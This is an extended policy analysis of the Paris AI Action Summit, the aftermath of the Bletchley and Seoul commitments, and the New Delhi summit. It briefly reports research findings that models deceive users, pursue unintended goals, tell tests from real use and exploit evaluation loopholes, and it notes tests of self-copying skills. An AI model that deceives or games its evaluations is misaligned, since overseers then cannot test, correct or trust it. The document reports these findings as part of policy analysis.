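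### Three disputed premises

The critics assumed that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years. Amodei wrote that AI systems would resemble a new country populated by highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly by 2030. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, was three to five years away. Transformer concluded that, if one believed the developers, the world had "perhaps two years". That is a little stronger than Amodei's claim, since it omits his "possibly" and his outer date of 2030.

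Many informed people did not accept these dates in early 2025. The International AI Safety Report allowed for anything from slow to extremely rapid progress. In his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued only that it would be reckless to ignore the possibility that the executives would do what they said, given the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors had committed. This weaker premise is much easier to defend, because a government can prepare for an event without thinking it likely.

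A second premise was that AI models already showed signs of the behaviour that could lead to loss of control. Amodei cited his company's research, which he said gave "significant evidence" that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals unless developers train them very carefully. Bouverot had said there was no evidence that AI systems would escape human control. The two statements are literally compatible, since researchers had seen deception in tests and most of them also agreed that the models of the day could not have escaped human control. The disagreement was over whether a government should act on the evidence of deception before models become able to escape.

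A year later, at the launch of the report's second edition, Bengio said that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. He was warning about what had since appeared in frontier models, but his remark also gives some support to those who had found the evidence thin in February 2025.

The third premise was that no other forum could do the job. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford asked who else was supposed to work out a common view of where AI was heading. Companies could not do it by themselves, he wrote, and individual governments faced a collective action problem, in which each gains by pressing ahead while the others hold back. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that governments were already discussing the wider social questions at the UN, the OECD, the G20 and elsewhere, while the Bletchley process had been unusual in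 its focus on extreme risks. On this argument, a summit that replaced frontier risk with access and jobs gave up one of the few venues for discussing extreme risks to cover topics that governments were already discussing elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute had planned on the same assumption. Its *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2024) contained separate requests to the French hosts, China, the United States, the EU's AI Office and the safety institutes, which few other meetings would have brought together.

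Safety work could partly continue without the summits. MacCarthy pointed out that the British and American safety institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in late 2024, without needing a summit. Connor Axiotes, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that the institutes hold their own conferences solely on safety. In late April 2025 Tegmark helped to organise a meeting of researchers in Singapore, where he found the mood "exactly the opposite of Paris", according to The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025). The participants agreed on key areas of work for containing dangers such as loss of control and easily accessible biological weapons. These efforts could replace the technical half of what Bletchley had started but not the diplomatic half, because two countries' testing agreements and a gathering of scientists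 cannot commit China, India and the United States to anything.

### Whether to sign a weak text

According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Wildeford was glad that the United States and the United Kingdom had stayed out. Mowshowitz agreed with Downing Street's stated reason for not signing but regretted that the Americans had, in his view, refused for the wrong reason. MacCarthy, by contrast, wanted both governments to sign because the text left out the dangers that worried the other three.

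The Future of Life Institute was not consistent. Its March newsletter, *Meet PERCEY*, called the American and British refusal to sign "another miss" at meaningful cooperation. The institute may have wanted a stronger text that everyone could sign, and regretted both the weak text and the split. But a country that followed the institute's February advice would have contributed to the outcome the newsletter criticized.

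Tegmark offered an explanation that would reconcile the two. In a statement printed in Davies's Euronews report, *'Devoid of any meaning'*, he said that "appeasing words that lack substance" were a step backwards, and that this weakness had led countries not to sign. His account matches the British explanation fairly well, but not the reported American objections, which were to things the French had put in.

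### The charge that safety was too narrow or speculative

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy, made the most developed case for the change. By his account, two public warnings in 2023 about the loss of human control and human extinction left politicians embarrassed to endorse what sounded like science fiction and afraid to dismiss it. So, he argued, they settled on the phrase "AI safety", which was vague enough to cover ordinary national security work while placating those who feared extinction. He considered the extinction fears "far-fetched" and a distraction from dangers that researchers had documented, and he hoped that Paris had ended their influence on policy.

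He still wanted governments to keep testing models for their ability to help amateurs build chemical or biological weapons, to produce disinformation and to assist with cyberattacks. He also wanted testing institutes to examine bias, because he thought developers should fix it in the model rather than leave it to the businesses that use the model.

MacCarthy therefore accepted misuse as a frontier risk but dismissed loss of control. The organisers of the Paris summit had made the same distinction in the brief for the trust track. But the closing statement dropped both risks, along with testing, so it does not show the "refocus" on genuine risks that he saw in Paris. The renamed AI Security Institute in London was a better example, because it did keep testing for misuse. MacCarthy also hoped its scientists would assess bias, but Kyle had already said at Munich that they would not be deciding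 what counts as bias.

His account of the earlier summits is also unfair to Seoul. He says governments there emphasised safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns", but ministers wrote whole sections on innovation and inclusion. He treats the risk of losing control of AI as speculative throughout and does not argue against it in any detail. "Speculative" was a defensible description in early 2025, but a speculative danger can still deserve some attention if it is bad enough.

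Tasioulas and his co-authors objected to the emphasis on safety for a different reason. They called the Paris statement a "welcome shift" from the rhetoric of safety and existential threat, because it reflected common concerns about sustainability, human rights, inclusion and especially the future of work. In their view, AI that serves workers would need action against monopolies, public incentives for tools that make people more productive, and unions strong enough to influence how employers use AI. They thought governments could not achieve this while safety remained the overarching framework for regulation. Someone who worries about extinction could support all of these measures. The conflict is over which subject organises the discussion, which matters when a summit has only two days.

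In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio (2025) held both views. She found Macron's broader agenda "commendable" and welcomed the investments, but counted the absence of substantial safety commitments among the summit's "real failures". She described the new approach as "safety-and-growth", as opposed to safety only, and objected that the summit had delivered only the growth part.

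The two sides disagreed about the facts of AI's energy use as well as its priority. Wildeford called the statement's focus on energy "nonsensical", because a single question to ChatGPT uses about as much as two minutes of YouTube. The Oxford authors described AI's environmental footprint as massive. Total energy use also depends on how many questions people ask, how much companies spend on training, and how many data centres they build, so the figure for one question doesn't settle the matter. In Paris, governments were celebrating plans for many data centres. An observatory that collects figures on electricity use is a sensible response to this disagreement, and it is one of the few parts of the statement that critics from several camps praised.

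### The pro-growth reading

American business groups and free-market think tanks were pleased with the summit, mostly because of Vance's speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* contrasted it with the "pessimistic and foreboding" tone of earlier meetings, where, the institute said, "anti-innovation interest groups" had tried to slow or even pause AI development. R Street also warned that strict rules would weaken Western companies and leave the market to autocratic governments, with consequences for free speech, privacy and the economy. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift" from treating AI as inherently a safety problem.

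Both pieces were aimed at American readers. R Street presented the speech as the end of a month in which Trump had reversed President Biden's AI policy. Richards went on to complain about proposed state laws in Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia, and asked Congress for a single national strategy. Neither examined what the French had done with the agenda before Vance arrived, so both credited him with a reset the hosts had been planning since the previous spring.

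Executives in the Grand Palais made a simpler version of the argument. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Arthur Mensch of Mistral wanted Europe and the world to adopt the technology faster. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Axios that the meeting had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul, and that people were excited and thought that "maybe we can figure out how to make this technology safe". All three sell AI, but they may still be right about the benefits. Delay can do harm, for example if a useful medical tool reaches patients later.

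The pro-growth case lacks a reason why governments had to choose between growth and safety. At Bletchley they had endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach in the same text that warned of catastrophic harm. Most of the leading American developers signed the Seoul commitments and kept developing AI. Wildeford shared much of the enthusiasm for growth. He listed half a dozen points on which he thought Vance was right, including excessive regulation in Europe, and he welcomed French investment because it would spread useful tools, put downward pressure on prices and give the United States a democratic competitor. He still thought optimism about AI "doesn't mean you can just wish the risks part away".

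Richards and MacCarthy also drew nearly opposite conclusions from the British institute's new name. Richards took it as a sign that other countries were turning from safety to opportunity, while MacCarthy took it as proof that testing for serious risks would continue under a more accurate label. The British government had said the institute's work would not change, which favours MacCarthy's reading, and Richards was right only about the message Britain wanted to send.

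### Critics concerned with present harms

Many groups that campaign on AI's present harms were dissatisfied with the summit, which suggests that the French had not simply replaced remote dangers with present ones.

On 10 February, before the leaders met, the European Trade Union Confederation, which represents 45 million workers, sent Macron an open letter setting out its demands (Davies, 2025, *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit*, Euronews). It wanted governments to commit to regulating AI in the workplace, give unions more seats at future summits, and enforce competition law strongly enough to break up the largest technology companies. It argued that a handful of monopolists would otherwise cancel out any benefits AI might bring workers.

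The governments met none of these demands in full. Their statement mentions avoiding market concentration but sets up no means of doing it, and on jobs it offers research. The unions did get one result from the week, a pledge on trustworthy AI at work signed by more than 70 employers, with commitments on collective bargaining, training and labour standards in the AI supply chain. Christy Hoffman had warned from the main stage that "many millions" of workers would probably lose their jobs to AI within five years, but she still commended the employers. In UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025), she called the pledge a complement to regulation and "not a replacement" for it. As with the Seoul commitments, companies promised something fairly specific, and no public authority would check whether they did it.

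Environmental critics also had mixed views of the summit. Müller and Spielkamp wrote *AI Action Summit in Paris* for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems. They were glad that the sustainability of AI had become a topic in international politics, and thought it would remain one. They also welcomed Current AI, the new foundation for public interest projects. But they thought governments had adopted the industry's belief that bigger models are better, and were using nuclear power as an excuse not to worry about the electricity. AlgorithmWatch declined to join the French government's Coalition for Sustainable AI, which it considered window-dressing because members take on no enforceable obligations. It instead joined a coalition of more than 100 civil society organisations.

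That refusal was similar to the Future of Life Institute's. Each organisation cared about a subject the French said they were addressing, but decided that putting its name to a weak document would do more harm than good. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique was more hopeful about the energy observatory, but told Davies that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London thought "action" should have included redress for harms researchers had already found. He also wanted more discussion of fair terms of trade between large technology companies and smaller countries.

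The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, had a more structural explanation. Its directors, Kak and Myers West, attended as delegates. They supported what they saw as the summit's attempt to interrupt years of AI boosterism with a vision of technology in the public interest, but feared that talk of a global race would overwhelm it. They wrote that companies and the governments courting them were setting the terms in private, and that those terms favoured a few firms that already controlled the infrastructure. They were also alarmed at how much military AI featured at the summit, a subject the closing statement does not address.

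Kak and Myers West had no interest in reviving the Bletchley agenda, but their diagnosis is close to that of Transformer's editors, who also accused governments of putting national industry before the public, and complained that participants had to sit through endless promotion of Mistral. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, drew a division that put these groups on the same side. She saw "accelerationists" who wanted more capital and energy and no guard rails, and a public interest camp that supported labour, sustainability, shared data, safety and oversight. She was pleased to hear Bouverot raise sustainability, jobs and public infrastructure at the opening, but by the end she described a "rupture".

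The summit got better reviews for including poorer countries. The French had promised this most insistently since the summer of 2024, and outside observers gave them more credit for it than for any other promise. Laura Kupe, who helped to run an official side event at which Barbados's technology minister gave the keynote speech, told New America that the summit's leaders had tried to involve such countries in setting a global agenda. She hoped this would continue. Faisal Lalani, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, agreed that the organisers had brought these countries into the discussions. He thought that future declarations should address their particular problems, include more commitments that they had initiated, and eventually lead to proportional representation in the bodies that govern AI.

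### Did Paris widen the agenda or replace part of it?

The French said they were broadening the conversation, while critics said safety had disappeared from it. A longer list of topics is consistent with both claims, since any addition to a two-day programme leaves less room for what was already there. A more useful test is whether frontier risk kept a place in absolute terms, as it did at Seoul despite that summit's longer list of topics. If Paris had widened the agenda while keeping frontier risk on it, one would expect some official time for the subject, at least one task for governments, some money, and some attention to promises that had fallen due.

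*Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio was then scientific director, announced that the report would inform the summit's discussions. People discussed it mostly at the edges of the programme. McDermid (2025), who took part in the summit, gave a more favourable account in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*. He found that safety "in all its forms" came across as a global challenge over five days of events, and he began with privacy. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, told Axios that "the right conversations are happening", even if the official results brought no tangible progress.

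Both accounts are credible, because they describe different parts of the week. CSIS said that civil society, academics and the safety institutes seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". OpenAI executives told Axios that, in private meetings, government leaders cared more about getting large data centres built in their countries than about safety. The week as a whole was therefore broader than Bletchley, but the part that leaders attended had dropped most of Bletchley's purpose.

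The tasks that the signatories set themselves are the best evidence that other topics replaced safety. They took on new work on access, energy and jobs but none on frontier risk, and they did not take up the thresholds that ministers had planned to propose before Paris.

The money in Paris went overwhelmingly to computing infrastructure, with far less for Current AI. India and France had both launched safety institutes, but Wildeford noted that these were mainly joint programmes between existing bodies, without new resources. The funding also looks like evidence that safety was being replaced, but it is weaker evidence, because most of the money was private investment and the earlier summits had not raised comparable sums for safety research either.

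Companies did more than governments to follow up on earlier commitments. Wildeford credited the summit's deadline with a "strong role in galvanizing commitments", since Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI had published safety frameworks in the run-up. Mowshowitz, though pessimistic overall, thought Amazon and Microsoft had made real attempts to work out when a model would be too dangerous to release. But the deadline had been set in Seoul, and the governments that met in Paris did not publicly review the resulting frameworks.

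A defender could answer that the French were still pursuing safety, but by a different method. A sympathetic report on the summit, hosted on the ITU's website, describes a "more pragmatic approach to safety" that looked to "tools not rules", and says Bengio's long report was out of step with it. A former Chinese ambassador to London reportedly described Bengio's report as "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Practical tools can do more for safety than declarations, but the ones shown in Paris were for problems such as child abuse material. No government presented a tool for testing whether a model could help build a weapon or evade its operators.

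On balance, the leaders replaced the frontier-risk part of the agenda, mostly with investment and access, while the events around them widened the agenda. The disappointment of the unions and AlgorithmWatch is good evidence that the leaders did not shift their focus mainly to present harms.

### Predictions made in February 2025

MacCarthy thought Paris offered a chance to marginalise existential risk "once and for all". Wildeford did not expect any such change to last. He wrote that opinion about AI had been very different in each year from 2022 to 2025, so it would probably be "quite different" again in 2026. He compared the mood to the early response to COVID, when people first dismissed the threat, then predicted that society would change permanently, and were wrong both times. He also thought France would come to regret ignoring the International AI Safety Report.

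Opinion was more divided on the summits themselves. Wildeford expected India, whose approach seemed close to France's, to repeat the French mistakes by default. Torchio considered the summit series the best remaining hope for international coordination. Some European officials told CSIS that they might ask for the summits to end and work through the UN and other existing bodies instead.

Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against steering the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals. He argued that a meeting covering acceleration, extreme risk and social harms would muddle all three and set their supporters against each other. He preferred a separate process for the most advanced models, which he thought the Trump administration might accept because it would not require broad regulation. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, also writing for RUSI, thought Britain and the EU could form an "AI risk management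 bloc". They suggested that Britain's refusal to sign might show it was willing to defend what Bletchley had begun.

Two critics thought that a disaster or a near miss might change governments' minds. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that a major international security incident involving a powerful future model "may raise the salience of AI risks". He expected countries to cooperate first against attacks by criminals and terrorists, because China, the United States and Britain all have far more computer systems to protect than any such group. Mowshowitz thought that if governments acted at all, it would "probably be in the wake of some new crisis". He warned that they would then be reacting in a hurry, with poor information and without the expertise or international agreements they could have been building in the meantime.

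## What became of the safety institutes, the scientific report and the company promises

The work that governments and companies had begun at Bletchley and Seoul continued after the Paris summit. In the autumn of 2026 the safety institutes, the scientific review and the companies' safety frameworks still existed, though several had new names or looser terms. Only the ministers' promise to propose shared risk thresholds seems to have disappeared.

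### Which companies published a safety framework

Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by the time of the Paris summit. Four more joined them later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR also keeps an independent list of what the companies have published.

An early edition of that list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published soon after the summit, included eleven companies. One of them, xAI, had published only a draft, which *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) dates to 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. In March METR (2025) listed twelve, because Nvidia had published too. So a little over half of the twenty signatories met the deadline or missed it by a few weeks.

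The number has not grown since. METR still counted twelve in December 2025, and Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, found twelve in September 2026.

| Position at the end of 2025 | Companies that signed at Seoul | Companies that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published by about the time of the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic |
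| Published by the end of March 2025 | None | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight companies in the last two rows as having broken their promise. METR judges two of them a little less harshly, because IBM had summarised its existing practices, though without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

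All three Chinese signatories and Mistral are in the bottom row. Mistral's presence there is more awkward for the French, because they had promoted the company throughout the summit and were well placed to press it to keep a promise that was due that week.

Only Nvidia published after the deadline. The other companies may have felt less pressure to publish because there was no public review in Paris, but some of the eight may not consider their models frontier models.

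### What the frameworks contain

The fullest assessment of the frameworks' quality comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have scored much higher without solving any open scientific problems.

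These marks are harsh partly because of the benchmark. Aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents to learn from, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also marked only what the documents promise, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had already criticised the Paris summit for neglecting the frameworks.

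Their detailed findings are more useful than the totals because some correspond to specific Seoul promises, such as the promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. On loss of control, the criteria called for safeguards, but most companies described open research questions instead.

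Many companies also used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and left it unclear who would have the final say. This vagueness, which the Seoul text shared, makes the promises hard to check. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies accountable.

### How companies changed their promises

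Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies and looked for changes that altered what a company had committed to. Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent place.

That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up a little under half of all changes. Meta alone added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision, and one recent Google DeepMind revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Counting changes also gives every commitment equal weight, so a new reporting rule can offset the loss of a safeguard.

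Another weakness of Zhu's method is that he used Claude, Anthropic's model, to help classify the changes, and no other person classified them independently. Other Claude models reached similar results on a sample, which suggests the categories are usable but doesn't rule out a bias the models share.

Two of his examples bear on the earlier summits. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up research once included, as an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. The revised version refers only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI promised in its first framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version replaced this with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. At Bletchley, OpenAI had agreed, with other companies, to support independent testing of its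 next models.

The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Zhu found that the rewrite weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral promises, but did not mention some of the smaller losses, such as a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

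The Seoul signatories had promised to stop work on a model if no safeguard was good enough, with no exception for a company whose rivals were catching up. A serious argument for such an exception is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. The joint promise was supposed to prevent this, because the rivals had signed it too.

Anthropic could reply that the Seoul commitments allow a company to revise its approach if it publicly explains why. Several companies already measured risk relative to their competitors when Stelling and colleagues read the frameworks in 2025, so Anthropic was not the first to take rivals into account. Anthropic has kept revising its policy, which had reached version 3.4 by the latest entry in METR's *Published company policies*.

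### Where law has taken over

Two sets of binding rules now cover part of what the companies had promised voluntarily. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to keep a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. According to Velasco and colleagues, the code built on commitments made at the summits.

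California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and to publish and justify any important change to it within thirty days. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

Both sets of rules make it harder for a company to go without a framework, but neither stops it from weakening the one it has. The rules also do less than one might expect to make such weakening visible. By Zhu's strict test, companies did not explain 64% of the changes clearly enough for a reader to tell what had changed and in which direction. The share was no lower in revisions made after the California law took effect, though eight pairs of documents are too few to prove much. Zhu wants regulators to require companies to list every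 significant change.

Britain has no equivalent law, and the government's update on AI policy in September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

### The American institute

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new body in its heading as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

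The new remit gives more attention to industry. In a presentation that month, NIST (2025) described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on what commercial AI could do but would still evaluate the safety and vulnerabilities of AI systems.

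Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the decision as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In an opinion piece that the Harvard Kennedy School excerpted, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, and thought the government now put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

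Events in 2026 gave some support to the first view. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess what it could do, according to *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it was worried that they could support cyberattacks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

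Within a year and a half of Vance's speech, his government was delaying the release of individual models, a step not proposed in any text from Bletchley or Seoul. In Anthropic's case the stated concern was national security and cyber misuse, the frontier risks that Vance had acknowledged in Paris. None of this is evidence that the government was similarly concerned about loss of control.

### Britain, France and the network

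The British institute kept testing models after the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it wrote that it had evaluated more than 30 advanced models since 2023. By then, models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half of the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The institute had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, but the work was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat the safeguards of one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

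The institute also tested some of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, one of the dangers the Seoul ministers had named. Britain's work on loss of control therefore continued under the institute's new name.

France created its institute, INESIA, at the end of January 2025, days before it hosted the summit. INESIA coordinates four existing public bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. This gives France people who can evaluate models, but INESIA has no large budget of its own. Its creation counts against the criticism that France dismissed safety altogether, although it was a small commitment beside the investments announced in Paris.

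In May 2024 the law firm Freshfields saw the plan for a network of institutes as one sign of "ever-increasing cooperation" between governments. The network survived, but in December 2025 its members dropped "safety" and "institutes" from its name, and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then neither the American nor the British member had "safety" in its own name. The network's new name suits governments that are willing to compare test methods but would rather not argue about what the tests are for.

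American officials became less reliable participants in international safety meetings generally. Uma Kalkar, who helps run a series of them, told Axios (2025) in September that Americans had attended her events but that there was "not necessarily always government presence". She did not think anyone was sidelining the subject. She thought participation depended on who was ready to have such conversations in a multilateral setting.

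### The second International AI Safety Report

Bengio and his colleagues published an interim update to their scientific review in October 2025 and a full second edition on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts helped with the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Staff at the British institute and at Mila ran the secretariat, so the British government was still paying for part of the work it had started at Bletchley.

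Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that nominated a member of the expert panel, along with the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The list includes China, India and France but not the United States, which backed the first edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts but had declined to support the final version, and the US government has not said why. The review therefore lacks the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based. It was still published, but the other governments did not adopt its findings as policy, since the panel gives only technical advice.

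The second edition is narrower than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities", and cites the Bletchley Declaration for that focus. Leaders in Paris had broadened the discussion a year earlier. The United Nations now covers the broader questions, and its own scientific panel has issued a first report, according to Brookings. This division of labour answers the French complaint about narrowness fairly well, because it widens the discussion without dropping frontier risk.

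The main conclusions about frontier risk are as follows:

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop such weapons. It is still hard to say how far the need for materials and equipment holds people back.
- **Cyberattacks.** Criminals and groups linked to states are using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The experts still could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.
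- **Loss of control.** Current systems lacked the abilities to cause it, but were improving at relevant skills such as working on their own.

The first edition had said much the same about loss of control, but the evidence from tests had changed. Models now more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so companies and institutes might test a model before release and miss a dangerous ability.

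*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) reports that many safeguards were improving but remained fallible. Bengio told Transformer that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and that it was now up to policymakers to act. The review includes only evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the models that worried the US government the following summer.

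### The missing risk thresholds

No group of governments seems to have published the shared risk thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the companies' thresholds in late 2025, they had to borrow standards from other industries. This is some indirect evidence that no agreed government list had been published, since it would have been the obvious standard to use.

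Legislators have set some related thresholds. The EU's original figure of 10^25 operations helps determine which models carry extra duties. California defines a catastrophic risk by its result, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But neither threshold specifies how capable a model has to be before it is too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

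Twelve companies have published rules for withholding a model, most of them vague. Governments have not agreed on any shared rules, and the United States intervened in 2026 one model at a time.

### The outcome of each commitment

These outcomes followed the Paris summit, but the summit did not necessarily cause them. The administration that renamed the American institute would have taken office regardless of the summit's agenda. Anthropic rewrote its policy a year after the summit, under pressure from competitors. The positive developments began before Paris, as the EU had already adopted its AI Act and governments had commissioned the scientific review at Bletchley.

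The thresholds are the most likely to have been dropped because of the summit itself, since ministers had aimed to agree on them by Paris. But the change of government in Washington might have ended that effort anyway, and agreeing on a number or a test would have been technically difficult whichever country hosted.

| Commitment | Made by | Outcome by autumn 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
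| Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risk | Governments at Bletchley | Continued | A second full review appeared in February 2026, without American backing |
| Write national policies based on risk | Governments at Bletchley | Continued, unevenly | The EU and California have binding rules; Britain has no frontier AI law |
| Develop government testing of new models | A smaller group of governments at Bletchley | Changed | The British and American bodies still test models, under new names |
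| Hold further summits | Governments at Bletchley | Changed | The meetings continued without "safety" in their titles |
| Link the safety institutes in a network | Leaders at Seoul | Changed | The network continues under a name that refers to measurement and science |
| Develop proposals for shared risk thresholds | Ministers at Seoul | Apparently dropped | No agreed thresholds have appeared |
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Companies at Seoul | Partly kept, then partly moved elsewhere | Twelve of twenty published; EU and Californian rules now cover many frameworks |
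| Stop work on a model if no safeguard is good enough | Companies at Seoul | Changed | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards |

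## The New Delhi summit and international talks on AI risk up to December 2026

In June 2025, four months after the Paris summit, G7 leaders met in Alberta, Canada, and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an analysis for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) saw this as one example of a wider retreat. The leaders promised to spread prosperity, meet AI's energy needs and help small firms adopt the technology. Their main worries were strain on power grids and "exclusion from today's technological revolution". Two years earlier, the same governments had drawn up a code of conduct for AI developers that covered biological threats and models able to copy themselves.

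Kraus gives further examples. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, AI companies signed a pledge to protect elections from AI-made deception, which lapsed at the end of that year and was not replaced in 2025. NATO planned to bring new technologies into use within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some "acquisition and procedural risks" in return. The NATO plan is mainly about buying equipment faster, so it is weak evidence about frontier risk.

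He blames the Trump administration for much of the change, but not all. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, although France had proposed covering such models 18 months earlier. In the meantime Mistral had raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". This supports the economic explanation for the French agenda.

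Kraus's history of the G7 also gives some reason to question the word "retreat". From 2016 to 2018 the group wrote mostly about AI's benefits, and risk became prominent only in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Over a decade, the caution of 2023 and 2024 looks more unusual than Paris does.

### The New Delhi summit

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one. In Paris, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had spoken about not leaving the "global South" behind, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*. The AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026 and was the first in the series held in a developing country. Delegations came from more than 100 countries. An exhibition with over 300 exhibitors ran alongside the talks, and the organisers extended it by a day because so many people wanted to see it.

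The organisers chose people, planet and progress as the summit's three themes, which they called sutras. Under these, seven working groups, or chakras, dealt with economic growth, access to AI resources, social inclusion, skills, science, energy efficiency and "safe and trusted AI". The last of these became "Secure and Trusted AI" in the declaration.

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published the New Delhi Declaration with its list of endorsers. In most sections, the governments describe a benefit of AI and then "take note of" a project that anyone may join. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, while "safety", "risk", "frontier" and "governance" do not occur.

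The paragraph on security comes closest to the concerns raised at Bletchley. The governments recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also wrote that it remained important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" but did not specify any, whereas the Bletchley signatories had named cybersecurity and biotechnology.

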